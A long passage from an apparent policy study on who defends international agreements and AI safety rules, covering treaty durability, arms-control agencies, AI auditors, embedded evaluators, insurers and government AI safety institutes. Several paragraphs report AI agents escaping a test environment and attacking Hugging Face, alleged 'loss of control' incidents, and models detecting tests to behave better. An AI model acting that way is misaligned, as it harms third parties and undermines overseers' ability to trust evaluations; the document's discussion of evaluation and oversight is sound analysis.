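The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by a two-thirds majority, which makes it a treaty in the narrow American sense. Presidents make most international agreements as executive agreements instead, usually authorized by an ordinary act of Congress. *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (Nyarko 2019) compares how long the two forms last.

The data cover 7,966 agreements concluded between 1982 and 2012, taken from the State Department's yearly list of those in force. Only 5% were treaties. An agreement counts as ended when it drops off the list, as 20% of them had. Because most were still in force in 2012, a simple average of lifespans would have been misleading. Nyarko instead used survival analysis, a method from medical research, to estimate the risk that an agreement ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The method can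 also compare agreements on the same subject, with the same partner and under the same president.

In Nyarko's working paper, a treaty's yearly risk of ending was about 27% of an executive agreement's when the president had weak support in the Senate and 31% when support was strong (*e* raised to the standard model's coefficients of −1.315 and −1.171). This fits the idea that a treaty signals more commitment when approval is harder to get, although the difference is small and Nyarko calls this part of the evidence preliminary.

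Nyarko estimates that a typical treaty from 1982 had a 15% chance of ending by 2012, compared with 50% for an executive agreement. These figures look like cumulative hazards, which are sums of yearly risks and not quite probabilities. Converting them to probabilities gives 14% and 39% (1 − *e*^−0.15 and 1 − *e*^−0.5), which nearly match another pair of figures in the working paper, and treaties are still much less likely to have ended.

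One objection is that presidents use treaties for the promises they take most seriously. Nyarko largely accepts this, and argues that it makes the treaty a useful signal to other governments. But it limits what negotiators can learn from the study, because if treaties last because of the promises presidents choose to put in them, sending a half-hearted promise to the Senate will not make it last. The Senate also removes the weakest candidates. For example, the test-ban treaty never took effect, so it is not in the data.

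Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, makes the more damaging criticism that governments intend many agreements to end. The United States and Taiwan, for instance, made four limited-term food-aid agreements in the 1950s and 1960s. A study like Nyarko's would record four endings, although the two governments kept cooperating throughout. In a random sample that included 76 agreements with American participation, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. Nyarko did not control for this, so the true gap in durability between the two is probably smaller than estimated, though Koremenos does not show that it disappears.

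The data also stop before the withdrawals of the Trump years. Nyarko cites earlier work by Koremenos, which found withdrawal clauses in 70% of a sample of agreements. A president can use such a clause whether or not the Senate voted on the agreement. The difference between treaties and executive agreements may also matter less than it did, because non-binding agreements increasingly overshadow both, according to *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022).

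### Why agencies make weak defenders

The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency helped to negotiate both treaties. Helms had long wanted to abolish it. In April 1997, days before the vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention, Clinton agreed to merge it into the State Department as part of the bargain to get the convention approved. Congress ordered the merger in October 1998, in the same omnibus law that contained the convention's implementing act.

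Agencies can do little to resist such decisions. The president proposes their budgets and appoints their heads. They cannot normally take the White House to court, because the Justice Department represents them, and the law restricts their use of public money to lobby Congress. A trade association can both sue and lobby, and the refrigerant makers sued the EPA in 2026. The Chemical Weapons Convention's national authority, like the national ozone offices under the Montreal Protocol, is also weak because it is a small unit inside a department with many other priorities. Congress named the department in the Act, but a secretary of state could leave the unit with hardly any staff.

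A government can also keep an agency and reverse its purpose. Yeaw and DiNanno both held posts with "arms control" in the title and used them to argue that the United States was at an intolerable disadvantage without testing. Many of the civil servants under them may have disagreed, but civil servants do not speak for the department.

Agencies that implement arms control are more likely to survive when the president also needs them for other work. In February 2025 the Trump administration dismissed more than 300 employees of the National Nuclear Security Administration, then reinstated most of them within days, once it realised that they looked after nuclear weapons. The nuclear weapons laboratories are even safer. Contractors run them, so their scientists are not civil servants, and senators from New Mexico and California protect their budgets. These protections do not extend to the moratorium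 on nuclear testing itself.

Agencies can slow things down because they know how the rules work, keep the records and can truthfully tell a president that an order will take years. The directors' annual reports have a little more influence, since the law guarantees that the directors' judgement reaches the president unaltered and then goes to Congress. Other people can then cite the reports in arguments, which is close to the role Dai assigns to international bodies with no power to punish.

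### The democratic objection

If these arrangements work, they make it harder for voters to reverse an agreement later. Thomas Jefferson argued in 1789 that the earth belongs to the living, and that every law should expire after 19 years. A voter in 2040 might ask why a bargain from 1997 should limit their choice. The objection is stronger when the agreement's defenders are a few companies. In the first chapter's invented example, five firms could afford to protect a rule that cost the public twice what the firms gained.

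One reply is that Congress can repeal an implementing act like any other law. American courts will also apply a new statute over an older treaty when the two conflict. Domestic stakeholders may lobby against repeal, but they cannot veto it. In practice, repeal usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature, so even a majority may be unable to pass it. But the alternative is often less democratic. A president can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention in 90 days without any vote, whereas an implementing act that survives withdrawal keeps the domestic rules in force until the elected legislature agrees to end them.

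Another reply is to set dates for reconsidering an agreement. Members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, agreed to decide after 25 years whether to continue it, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. Koremenos describes a 1962 coffee agreement that gave Brazil and Colombia such large export quotas that African growers would hardly have accepted it as a permanent deal. The fixed term made cooperation possible. Governments renegotiated the agreement three times, and Brazil's share fell from 39% to 31%.

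Review dates have a drawback, as the USMCA's exporters found in July 2026. The risk depends largely on whether the agreement lapses or continues if nobody acts. Suppose, using invented odds, that an agreement lapses unless every government renews it every six years, and that the chance of a refusal is 30% each time. Its chance of surviving five reviews is then 17%. If it instead continues unless a legislature votes to leave, with a 5% chance of that at each review, its chance of surviving is 77%. Voters get a regular say under both designs, but under the second, one reluctant president can't end the agreement by doing nothing.

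Leaving an agreement can also bind later voters. If the United States tested a weapon and China, Russia and others followed, no future president could undo what those countries had learned. This argument is strongest when the harm is permanent. It is a weak defense of a clause like the one that protected American users of methyl bromide, which served one industry and could have expired with little loss to anyone else.

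### What has held so far

The Chemical Weapons Convention has not faced a determined attempt at withdrawal. Trump's January 2026 withdrawal list did not include the OPCW. The statute and the Commerce Department's rules remain in place, and companies still file their reports. Enforcement is the least certain level, because much of it depends on a few offices that any president could shrink.

For nuclear testing, the first two levels have offered almost no protection. The United States never joined the test-ban treaty, and the statutory ban lapsed in 1998. There was also no agency rule to defend, only a presidential policy that officials openly disowned in 2026. The stewardship budget and the practice of not testing have survived so far.

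## AI developers, auditors and insurers as possible defenders of safety rules

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made safety commitments since 2024. None is a treaty, and only some are legally binding. But companies have begun to spend money because of them, partly on outside organisations that test models and check safety procedures. This spending could create groups with something to lose if the commitments ended, though these groups might defend their own income more than the commitments, as the weapons laboratories did.

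### Three commitments and who earns from them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025 that defined which risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. About a dozen published one. The commitments set no penalties and did not require an audit, so a company that ignored them risked only its reputation, and hardly anyone's income depended on them.

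California later gave part of this promise legal force through SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish a framework, follow it and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, endorsed the bill. It had published its own framework in 2023, so the law required little more of it and made rivals do something similar. But its endorsement is poor evidence that the Seoul commitments created a supporter, because Anthropic's framework predated them.

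The European Union's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, or almost $2 billion for a company that takes in $65 billion a year. Companies can show that they comply by signing a code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety. Signing gives companies some protection from fines, but they would not need it if the rules disappeared. The lawyers and compliance staff who apply the rules have a clearer interest in keeping them.

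President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page accord with four layers of control. Each company is to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the process. The commitment is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method.

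After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies that signed the Accord had agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month. They would also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors therefore gain six likely customers. The developers may gain some time without a stricter federal law, although the Accord says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", as quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

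### A developer has no substitute to sell

DuPont could give up CFCs because they were a small part of its business and it expected to sell substitutes. A frontier AI developer would find it much harder to accept a rule that slowed down its newest models, because they bring in most of its money, demand for them is growing fast, and it would have no substitute to sell.

A safer model could in principle play the role that CFC substitutes did. Businesses will pay more for software that doesn't leak their data or break into other companies' systems. But customers can't easily tell which model is safer, though they notice at once which is more capable. Refrigerator makers also had to buy a substitute once CFCs were illegal, whereas no AI rule in force has taken less safe models off the market in the same way.

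AI developers resemble chemical producers in wanting a rule to bind their rivals. If a company with $60 billion in yearly revenue paused alone for six months and permanently lost a tenth of its customers, it would lose $6 billion a year. If every developer paused at once, its customers would have no better product to switch to, and it would lose mainly the growth it would have had in those months. Such a company might reasonably ask for a common rule while refusing to pause alone.

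In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a 2023 promise to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. It had made a similar promise in Seoul. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over competitors. Then in September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the whole industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

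Jensen Huang of Nvidia disagreed and said each company should hold back any product it was not confident about. Nvidia sells chips to most of the developers, so it would lose orders in a general slowdown without gaining on any rival.

OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules three days before Amodei's essay, as Reuters reported. The company was under heavy pressure at the time. Over the summer, its AI agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Hundreds of agents eventually joined the operation. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* describes the incident. In November, California's attorney general sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

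As with DuPont in 1986, the threat of regulation probably explains the timing of OpenAI's support. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to prefer a federal law, which could replace many state laws. In March 2025, it had asked Washington to override state AI laws, much as manufacturers had welcomed the AIM Act's limits on state HFC rules. A better test of its support will come when Congress has a bill that includes penalties.

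### Political money on both sides

Election spending is stronger evidence of commitment than an essay because it costs more. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political committee that favours one national framework and opposes most state regulation of AI. It said it raised $125 million that year. According to its federal filings, its largest backers were the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with his wife Anna. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Meta had put about $65 million into its own committees by February 2026, mainly for state elections.

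On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The gift came less than two weeks before the company dropped its pause pledge. These early figures show that the industry had no common position and that the opponents of state rules started with several times as much money. They leave out most of the election year and Public First Action's other donors, so they can't show the final balance.

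Brockman also signed the White House Accord for OpenAI, according to IANS. Someone can consistently support voluntary audits and pay to defeat the legislator who wrote a binding law, but a person who did both would be an unreliable defender of the audits if they began to hurt the company. Brockman donated his own money to Leading the Future, and OpenAI's official position was by then more favourable to regulation than the committee's.

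Anthropic's $20 million is the best evidence of a developer paying to defend safety rules. But its founders cared about AI risk before any of these commitments existed, so the rules probably did not create its interest. Anthropic would also gain if its rivals had to match what it already spends on safety. Both motives could keep it supporting regulation for years, though the fact that it dropped its pause pledge suggests that competition can override them.

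### What the state laws would pay for

Auditors could have a simpler interest, since a law that requires audits gives them customers. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly outside audits of large developers from 2028. This requirement is narrower than many researchers want, because an auditor can check whether a company follows its own safety plan without testing any models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reported in September that no law yet required third-party evaluations. The EU's code of practice comes fairly close to requiring them, because signatories promise to use outside evaluators unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified.

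California legislators proposed two other ways to create a market. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify developers. Certified developers would have had some protection in lawsuits over harm caused by their models. This design is clever because both the certifiers and the certified companies would lose something if the law were repealed. But the protection would weaken the legal position of people injured by the models, who can't know beforehand that they will be injured. AB 1405, introduced the same year, would have required AI auditors to enrol in a public register and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct.

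Estimates of the AI assurance industry's size depend on which organisations are counted. A 2024 British government study found 524 firms selling AI assurance in the United Kingdom, with about 12,600 staff and £1 billion in yearly value added. Most were consultancies and software companies with other lines of business, and only 84 specialised in AI assurance. Few of the 524 could test a frontier model. Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organisations worldwide do evaluations.

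AI auditors have a short lobbying record. Fathom has campaigned for laws that would create "independent verification organisations", but it does not sell the audits itself. Evaluators have formed an industry group, the AI Evaluator Forum, and Apollo Research's chief executive has testified in the US Senate. There is little sign of a well-funded trade association with lawyers, like the ones that sued over the HFC deadlines.

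### How much an audit industry could spend on politics

Suppose a law covers ten developers and each pays $5 million a year for its audit. The auditors take in $50 million a year and keep a fifth, or $10 million, as profit. By the first chapter's method, a ten-percentage-point rise in the law's chance of surviving the coming year is worth $1 million to the auditors together. If ten years of profit are at stake instead of one, the same rise is worth about $7.7 million at a 5% discount rate. Both sums are much smaller than Leading the Future's $125 million.

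The fee would barely affect a large developer. Reuters, citing a source, reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate, the company would take in $5 million in about 40 minutes.

The assumed fee may be far too low. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in independent evaluation over five years. Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year. The second column below assumes that each of the ten developers pays that much.

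| | $5 million per developer | $200 million per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' yearly income | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Auditors' yearly profit at 20% | $10 million | $400 million |
| Value of ten more points of survival, one year | $1 million | $40 million |
| Value of ten more points of survival, ten years | $7.7 million | $309 million |
| Fee as a share of $65 billion in revenue | 0.008% | 0.3% |

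An industry of the second size could afford serious lobbying. But the ten developers could afford more, and their attitude toward auditors would depend less on the fee than on what the auditors could stop. If an audit delayed a new model and cost a company with $65 billion in yearly revenue 1% of that revenue, the loss would be $650 million, or 130 times the smaller fee. Developers therefore have a strong reason to resist auditors who can delay a release and little reason to resist those who only write reports, though the auditors' profits would be about the same in both cases.

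An audit industry might defend the wrong thing, because its income depends on audits taking place, whether or not they find anything. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Some models can also detect testing and may behave better as a result. A lobby could therefore keep a yearly audit in law long after it stopped being informative.

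### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI says it has let outside groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The groups usually have to work quickly, shortly before a release. In 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days of access to the Astra model and got four. According to the voluntary standard that SecureBio and several other evaluators follow, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

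In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei promised to admit "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access and can watch a model throughout its training and talk to the staff. Altman promised the same, and by the end of November both companies had announced these arrangements. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo would get more work if companies accepted this argument, though that does not make it wrong.

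| Evaluator | Developer | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| Accenture, through its AI business Faculty | Anthropic | Try to make models misbehave, assess their alignment, test safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Examine the inner workings of models during training |
| METR | OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards, and test its monitoring |
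| Transluce | OpenAI | Look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests |

ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its agreements to the Accord, which makes them the clearest case so far of a company attributing spending to the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of organisations but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised, because OpenAI decides what each one may see. He also thinks Goodfire's part resembles ordinary contract work, since Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

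Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says it is essential that Apollo be free to explain the limits of its work publicly. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may report the refusal.

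Those terms matter more because in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, an embedded evaluator is much less useful if staff think they could lose their jobs for talking to it.

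These contracts are also short and easy to end. An evaluator that has hired people to work inside a developer has some sunk investment, but its main asset is skilled staff, whom other employers would gladly hire. Business Standard reports that METR has raised plenty of money but still struggles to hire enough researchers. If the Accord lapsed, most evaluation staff would quickly find other work in AI, often at higher pay and possibly at the developers, so they would have less reason to fight than the owner of a refrigeration factory.

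### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Accenture has the money and political influence that small evaluators lack, but it also has a conflict of interest. In December 2025, it and Anthropic set up a joint business group to sell Claude to large companies, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on the model, according to Anthropic (2025). A harsh report on Claude could therefore hurt Accenture's sales. NPR points out that the companies' announcements of the evaluation partnership did not mention this conflict. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so even $200 million of evaluation work would be a small part of its business, which it could give up to keep a more valuable customer.

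The same day, more than 100 AI researchers called for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". They said evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier developers and should accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture seems not to meet the first condition. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* also reports that Anthropic wants such work to be funded by pooled or government money in the long term, but is paying Accenture directly for now because the work is urgent.

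METR, by contrast, takes no payment from AI companies, but it depends on them for early access to models and free computing power, which it says encourages a "cordial relationship". For *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the participating companies' internal models, and each company approved which of its confidential information could appear in the public version. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports similar attacks on evaluators with links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. If one party comes to see the evaluators as opponents, the evaluators will have the same trouble influencing it as the Democratic governors had over the Paris Agreement.

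Financial independence also makes METR a weaker lobby. An evaluator that earns nothing from a mandate loses no income when the mandate ends, and American charities face limits on how much they can spend on lobbying. A commercial auditor has more reason to defend the law, but less reason to report that a client has broken it. The best way to reduce this conflict of interest is probably to change who chooses and pays the auditor.

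There is unusually good evidence from outside AI that auditors report more accurately when the companies they audit don't choose or pay them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had long hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues published an experiment in 2013 in which the regulator randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. For AI, a public body could assign the auditors, with funding from a levy on all covered developers. This would be harder to run than the Gujarat scheme because inspectors can remeasure a chimney's emissions, but there is no agreed way to measure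 whether a model is safe. There are also only a few dozen evaluators to choose from, so random assignment might send a biology specialist to test a model's hacking abilities.

Under such a levy, auditors would still have a stake in the law, because their income would depend on the audit requirement. No single developer could take that income away by hiring a more lenient auditor.

### What insurers stand to lose

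Insurers profit from safety rules when the rules prevent claims. American fire insurers helped fund Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment in the 1890s. Its certificates became a condition for selling many products. A few companies hope to repeat this with AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, audits businesses' AI agents against its own standard and sells insurance to those that pass.

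Many established insurers have instead moved away from covering AI risks. In 2025 several, including W. R. Berkley, asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies. An insurer that excludes a risk has no reason to care whether a rule reduces it. The exclusions could still help indirectly, because a business without cover may demand more evidence of safety from the developer whose model it uses.

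Insurers have limited reason to prevent the worst accidents because every policy caps what they pay. Suppose a developer's policy pays at most $300 million, and there is a 1% chance each year of an accident that causes $10 billion of damage. A safety measure that costs $20 million a year would halve this chance. It would save society an expected $50 million a year but save the insurer only $1.5 million, so the insurer would not insist on it. Insurers are therefore more plausible defenders of rules against frequent, moderate losses, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's files, than of rules against catastrophe. A law that made developers carry far more cover would increase insurers' stake in preventing catastrophe, if insurers were willing to sell it.

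### Safety tools and chips as products

Goodfire sells software for examining the inside of a model, and Apollo offers a monitoring product called Watcher. According to a press report that Mowshowitz cites, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Such companies can grow large without any safety rule because their tools also help developers find ordinary faults. The tools are therefore more likely to survive a government hostile to safety rules, but their makers could also ignore the repeal of a safety law.

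Hardware that verifies compliance would depend more on an agreement. Researchers have proposed attaching a secure processor to each AI chip that could, for example, confirm how large a training run was without revealing anything else about it. Few customers would pay for this unless a rule required it. If governments agreed to limit training runs, a supplier that earned $100 on each of five million chips (both numbers are invented) would take in $500 million a year. It would also have built production lines with few other uses, leaving it in much the same position as ICI with its HFC plant.

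Designs for verification devices are still mostly at the research stage, and Nvidia, the obvious manufacturer, is reluctant. When members of Congress proposed in 2025 that exported AI chips should be able to report their location, Nvidia publicly objected to building kill switches and back doors into its products. It later developed optional software that lets customers track where their chips are. Nvidia would earn far less from a verification feature than it could lose from a limit on chip sales, so a smaller supplier that makes only the verification device is more likely to defend the rules.

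### Europe's postponed deadline

The EU has already tested whether companies that prepare for an AI rule will defend it. The AI Act has separate duties for "high-risk" systems, which employers, banks, schools and police might use to make decisions about people. These duties were to begin on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a law that took effect on 27 July. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The EU did not change the dates for the rules on general-purpose models.

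The main business campaign was for delay. In July 2025 executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. More than 100 civil-society groups opposed the Commission's plan to loosen its digital laws that November. Banks, software suppliers and consultancies had spent money preparing for the original deadline, but no large group of companies seems to have fought for it the way Hillphoenix and Lennox fought for the American HFC deadlines.

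The Act's design helps explain this. Most providers of high-risk systems may assess their own compliance, so the Act guaranteed outside auditors relatively little work. The official technical standards were also late, so companies could hire lawyers and begin their paperwork but could not yet build products to the final specification. Hillphoenix, by contrast, knew which refrigerants would be legal. Much of what companies had spent also kept its value. A bank's inventory of its AI systems, for example, will still be useful in 2027. Consultants may even earn more from a delay, since clients need advice on the old rule, the change and the new rule.

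A government that wants defenders for an AI rule should therefore probably publish the technical standard well before the deadline and require some outside checks. Otherwise, firms that dislike the rule will have a definite cost to complain about, while firms that prepared for it will have little to lose if it is repealed.

### Rules that suit the largest firms

Developers may defend a rule because it keeps out competitors. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in yearly revenue, 130 times the share for a company with $65 billion. SB 53 eases the burden on smaller companies by applying its main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A fee proportional to revenue would also help smaller companies, without imposing the whole cost at once when a company crosses the threshold.

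The content of the rules can favour incumbents even when the fees do not. Under the Accord, the six signatories will meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They know the most about their own models, as the chemical companies did about substitutes, but they could easily agree on checks that all six already pass or that are designed for companies with a large internal safety team. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but warned against leaving oversight to a handful of entities, according to The Straits Times. Microsoft has its own interest in giving this warning because it is not a signatory.

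Public bodies could write the standards after consulting the companies, and let smaller developers and outside researchers challenge the standards. They could also publish the reasons for each threshold and set a date to review it. These steps would make the rules fairer, but might reduce support from the firms that would have gained most without them.

### Which commitments have held

Governments have no AI safety treaty to leave, and the Seoul commitments have no penalty or exit procedure. Anthropic could drop its version of their central promise by editing its own policy. California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act remain law, although President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court. The EU eased the AI Act's detailed duties for high-risk systems before they took effect.

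Enforcement has barely started. California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that one state is willing to confront a large developer, but the case is new and the White House still describes its own approach as self-policing. Private companies have made the most progress. OpenAI and Anthropic have paid for outside evaluators or given them access, though no law requires it, and they are free to end those arrangements when the current contracts expire. The Accord's other signatories have until 31 December to hire an auditor.

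## AI safety institutes and researchers as possible defenders of cooperation

OpenAI and Anthropic can end their arrangements with outside evaluators. AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and study their risks. Taxpayers fund the institutes, so the companies have less power over them. But developers can still refuse to hand over their models, and ministers can cut the institutes' budgets.

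### From Bletchley to a network of institutes

In 2023 the British government gave £100 million to a Frontier AI Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. In the same week the US Commerce Department announced an institute with the same name. The department placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards and rarely enforces them. Congress provided up to $10 million for the first year.

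Neither institute could order a company to submit a model for testing. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. By the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

Nine countries and the European Union formed an International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with the United States as chair. Its members ran the same tests on the same model to find out why their results differed. The network had no treaty and no common budget, so a government could stop taking part without breaking any promise.

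### What the Trump administration kept

On his first day back in office, President Trump revoked the Biden order that had given the American institute much of its work. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. Longterm Wiki, a machine-written reference site, mentions 73 layoffs at NIST that spring, but it is unclear how many of them were at the institute.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but kept most of its testing work. According to SSTI, an American non-profit that follows science policy, CAISI would be industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and joint research, and would still make voluntary agreements with developers.

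The testing agreements survived, and more were added later. Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* describes three new agreements for pre-release testing and security research. NIST also lists an evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and an agreement to help the government's purchasing agency evaluate AI.

The international work changed more. A NIST slide presentation (2026) lists CAISI's aims as of March, including shaping "the international environment to support the adoption of U.S. AI" and tracking competition with China. The international network dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025 and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United States stayed in, but Britain took over as coordinator.

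So the administration mostly kept what it could use. Tests of Chinese models helped it compete with China, and tests of American models helped it learn about dangers to national security. For much the same reason, it had quickly rehired the nuclear weapons staff it dismissed in 2025.

### A centre without a director

CAISI had a much worse year in 2026. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, an Associated Press story in La Nación, the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been acting director since. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

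After Trump began calling AI "super intelligence", CAISI also had its name changed, and by October it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. That month CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported a plan for three senior officials to answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money.

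The centre still publishes some material, including guidance on responding to incidents during AI training. NIST also lists an item on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released in August. On 24 November the centre asked for comments on a draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. Public reports on American models seem to be missing, and these matter most to anyone checking whether American developers keep their promises.

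### Why developers lobbied for a tester

In October 2024, more than 60 companies, universities and non-profits asked Congress to write the American institute into law before the end of the year. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta. Congress did not act, but by August 2026 OpenAI was asking policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Developers benefit from government testing. Officials with security clearances know things about weapons that a company's own staff can't, and developers can more easily argue that states need not write their own rules if a federal body already tests their models. The tests also place little burden on developers as long as they are voluntary. Like the private auditors, the centre would probably lose some of its support if it could delay a release.

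The institute probably did not create this support. The companies signed the letter within a year of the institute's opening, and several had already backed voluntary testing, perhaps partly to avoid compulsory rules. Their lobbying has achieved little so far. Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for 2026, the same as in its first year.

### The bill to give the centre a legal basis

One commerce secretary created the centre and another renamed it without asking Congress. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would put it into law under a new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Its sponsor, the California Republican Jay Obernolte, called the sum "insufficient" and proposed $100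 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew what the centre needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire.

Authorising money only permits Congress to spend it. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate spending law each year, so a centre with $100 million authorised could receive only $10 million. A statute would mainly make the centre harder to abolish and give it tasks it could not simply drop.

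Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a broader bill that would establish the centre in law, set safety rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. Overriding state laws gives industry a reason to support the bill, just as limits on state rules gave refrigerant makers a reason to support the AIM Act. But it also exposes the centre to a dispute over state laws in which it has no part.

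In late November Obernolte still hoped to pass a bill before Democrats take control of the House on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). That bill, probably the broader version, would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Democrats have little reason to hurry, since they can write their own bill in January. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for compulsory safety frameworks but expects divided government to make the timing of any law uncertain.

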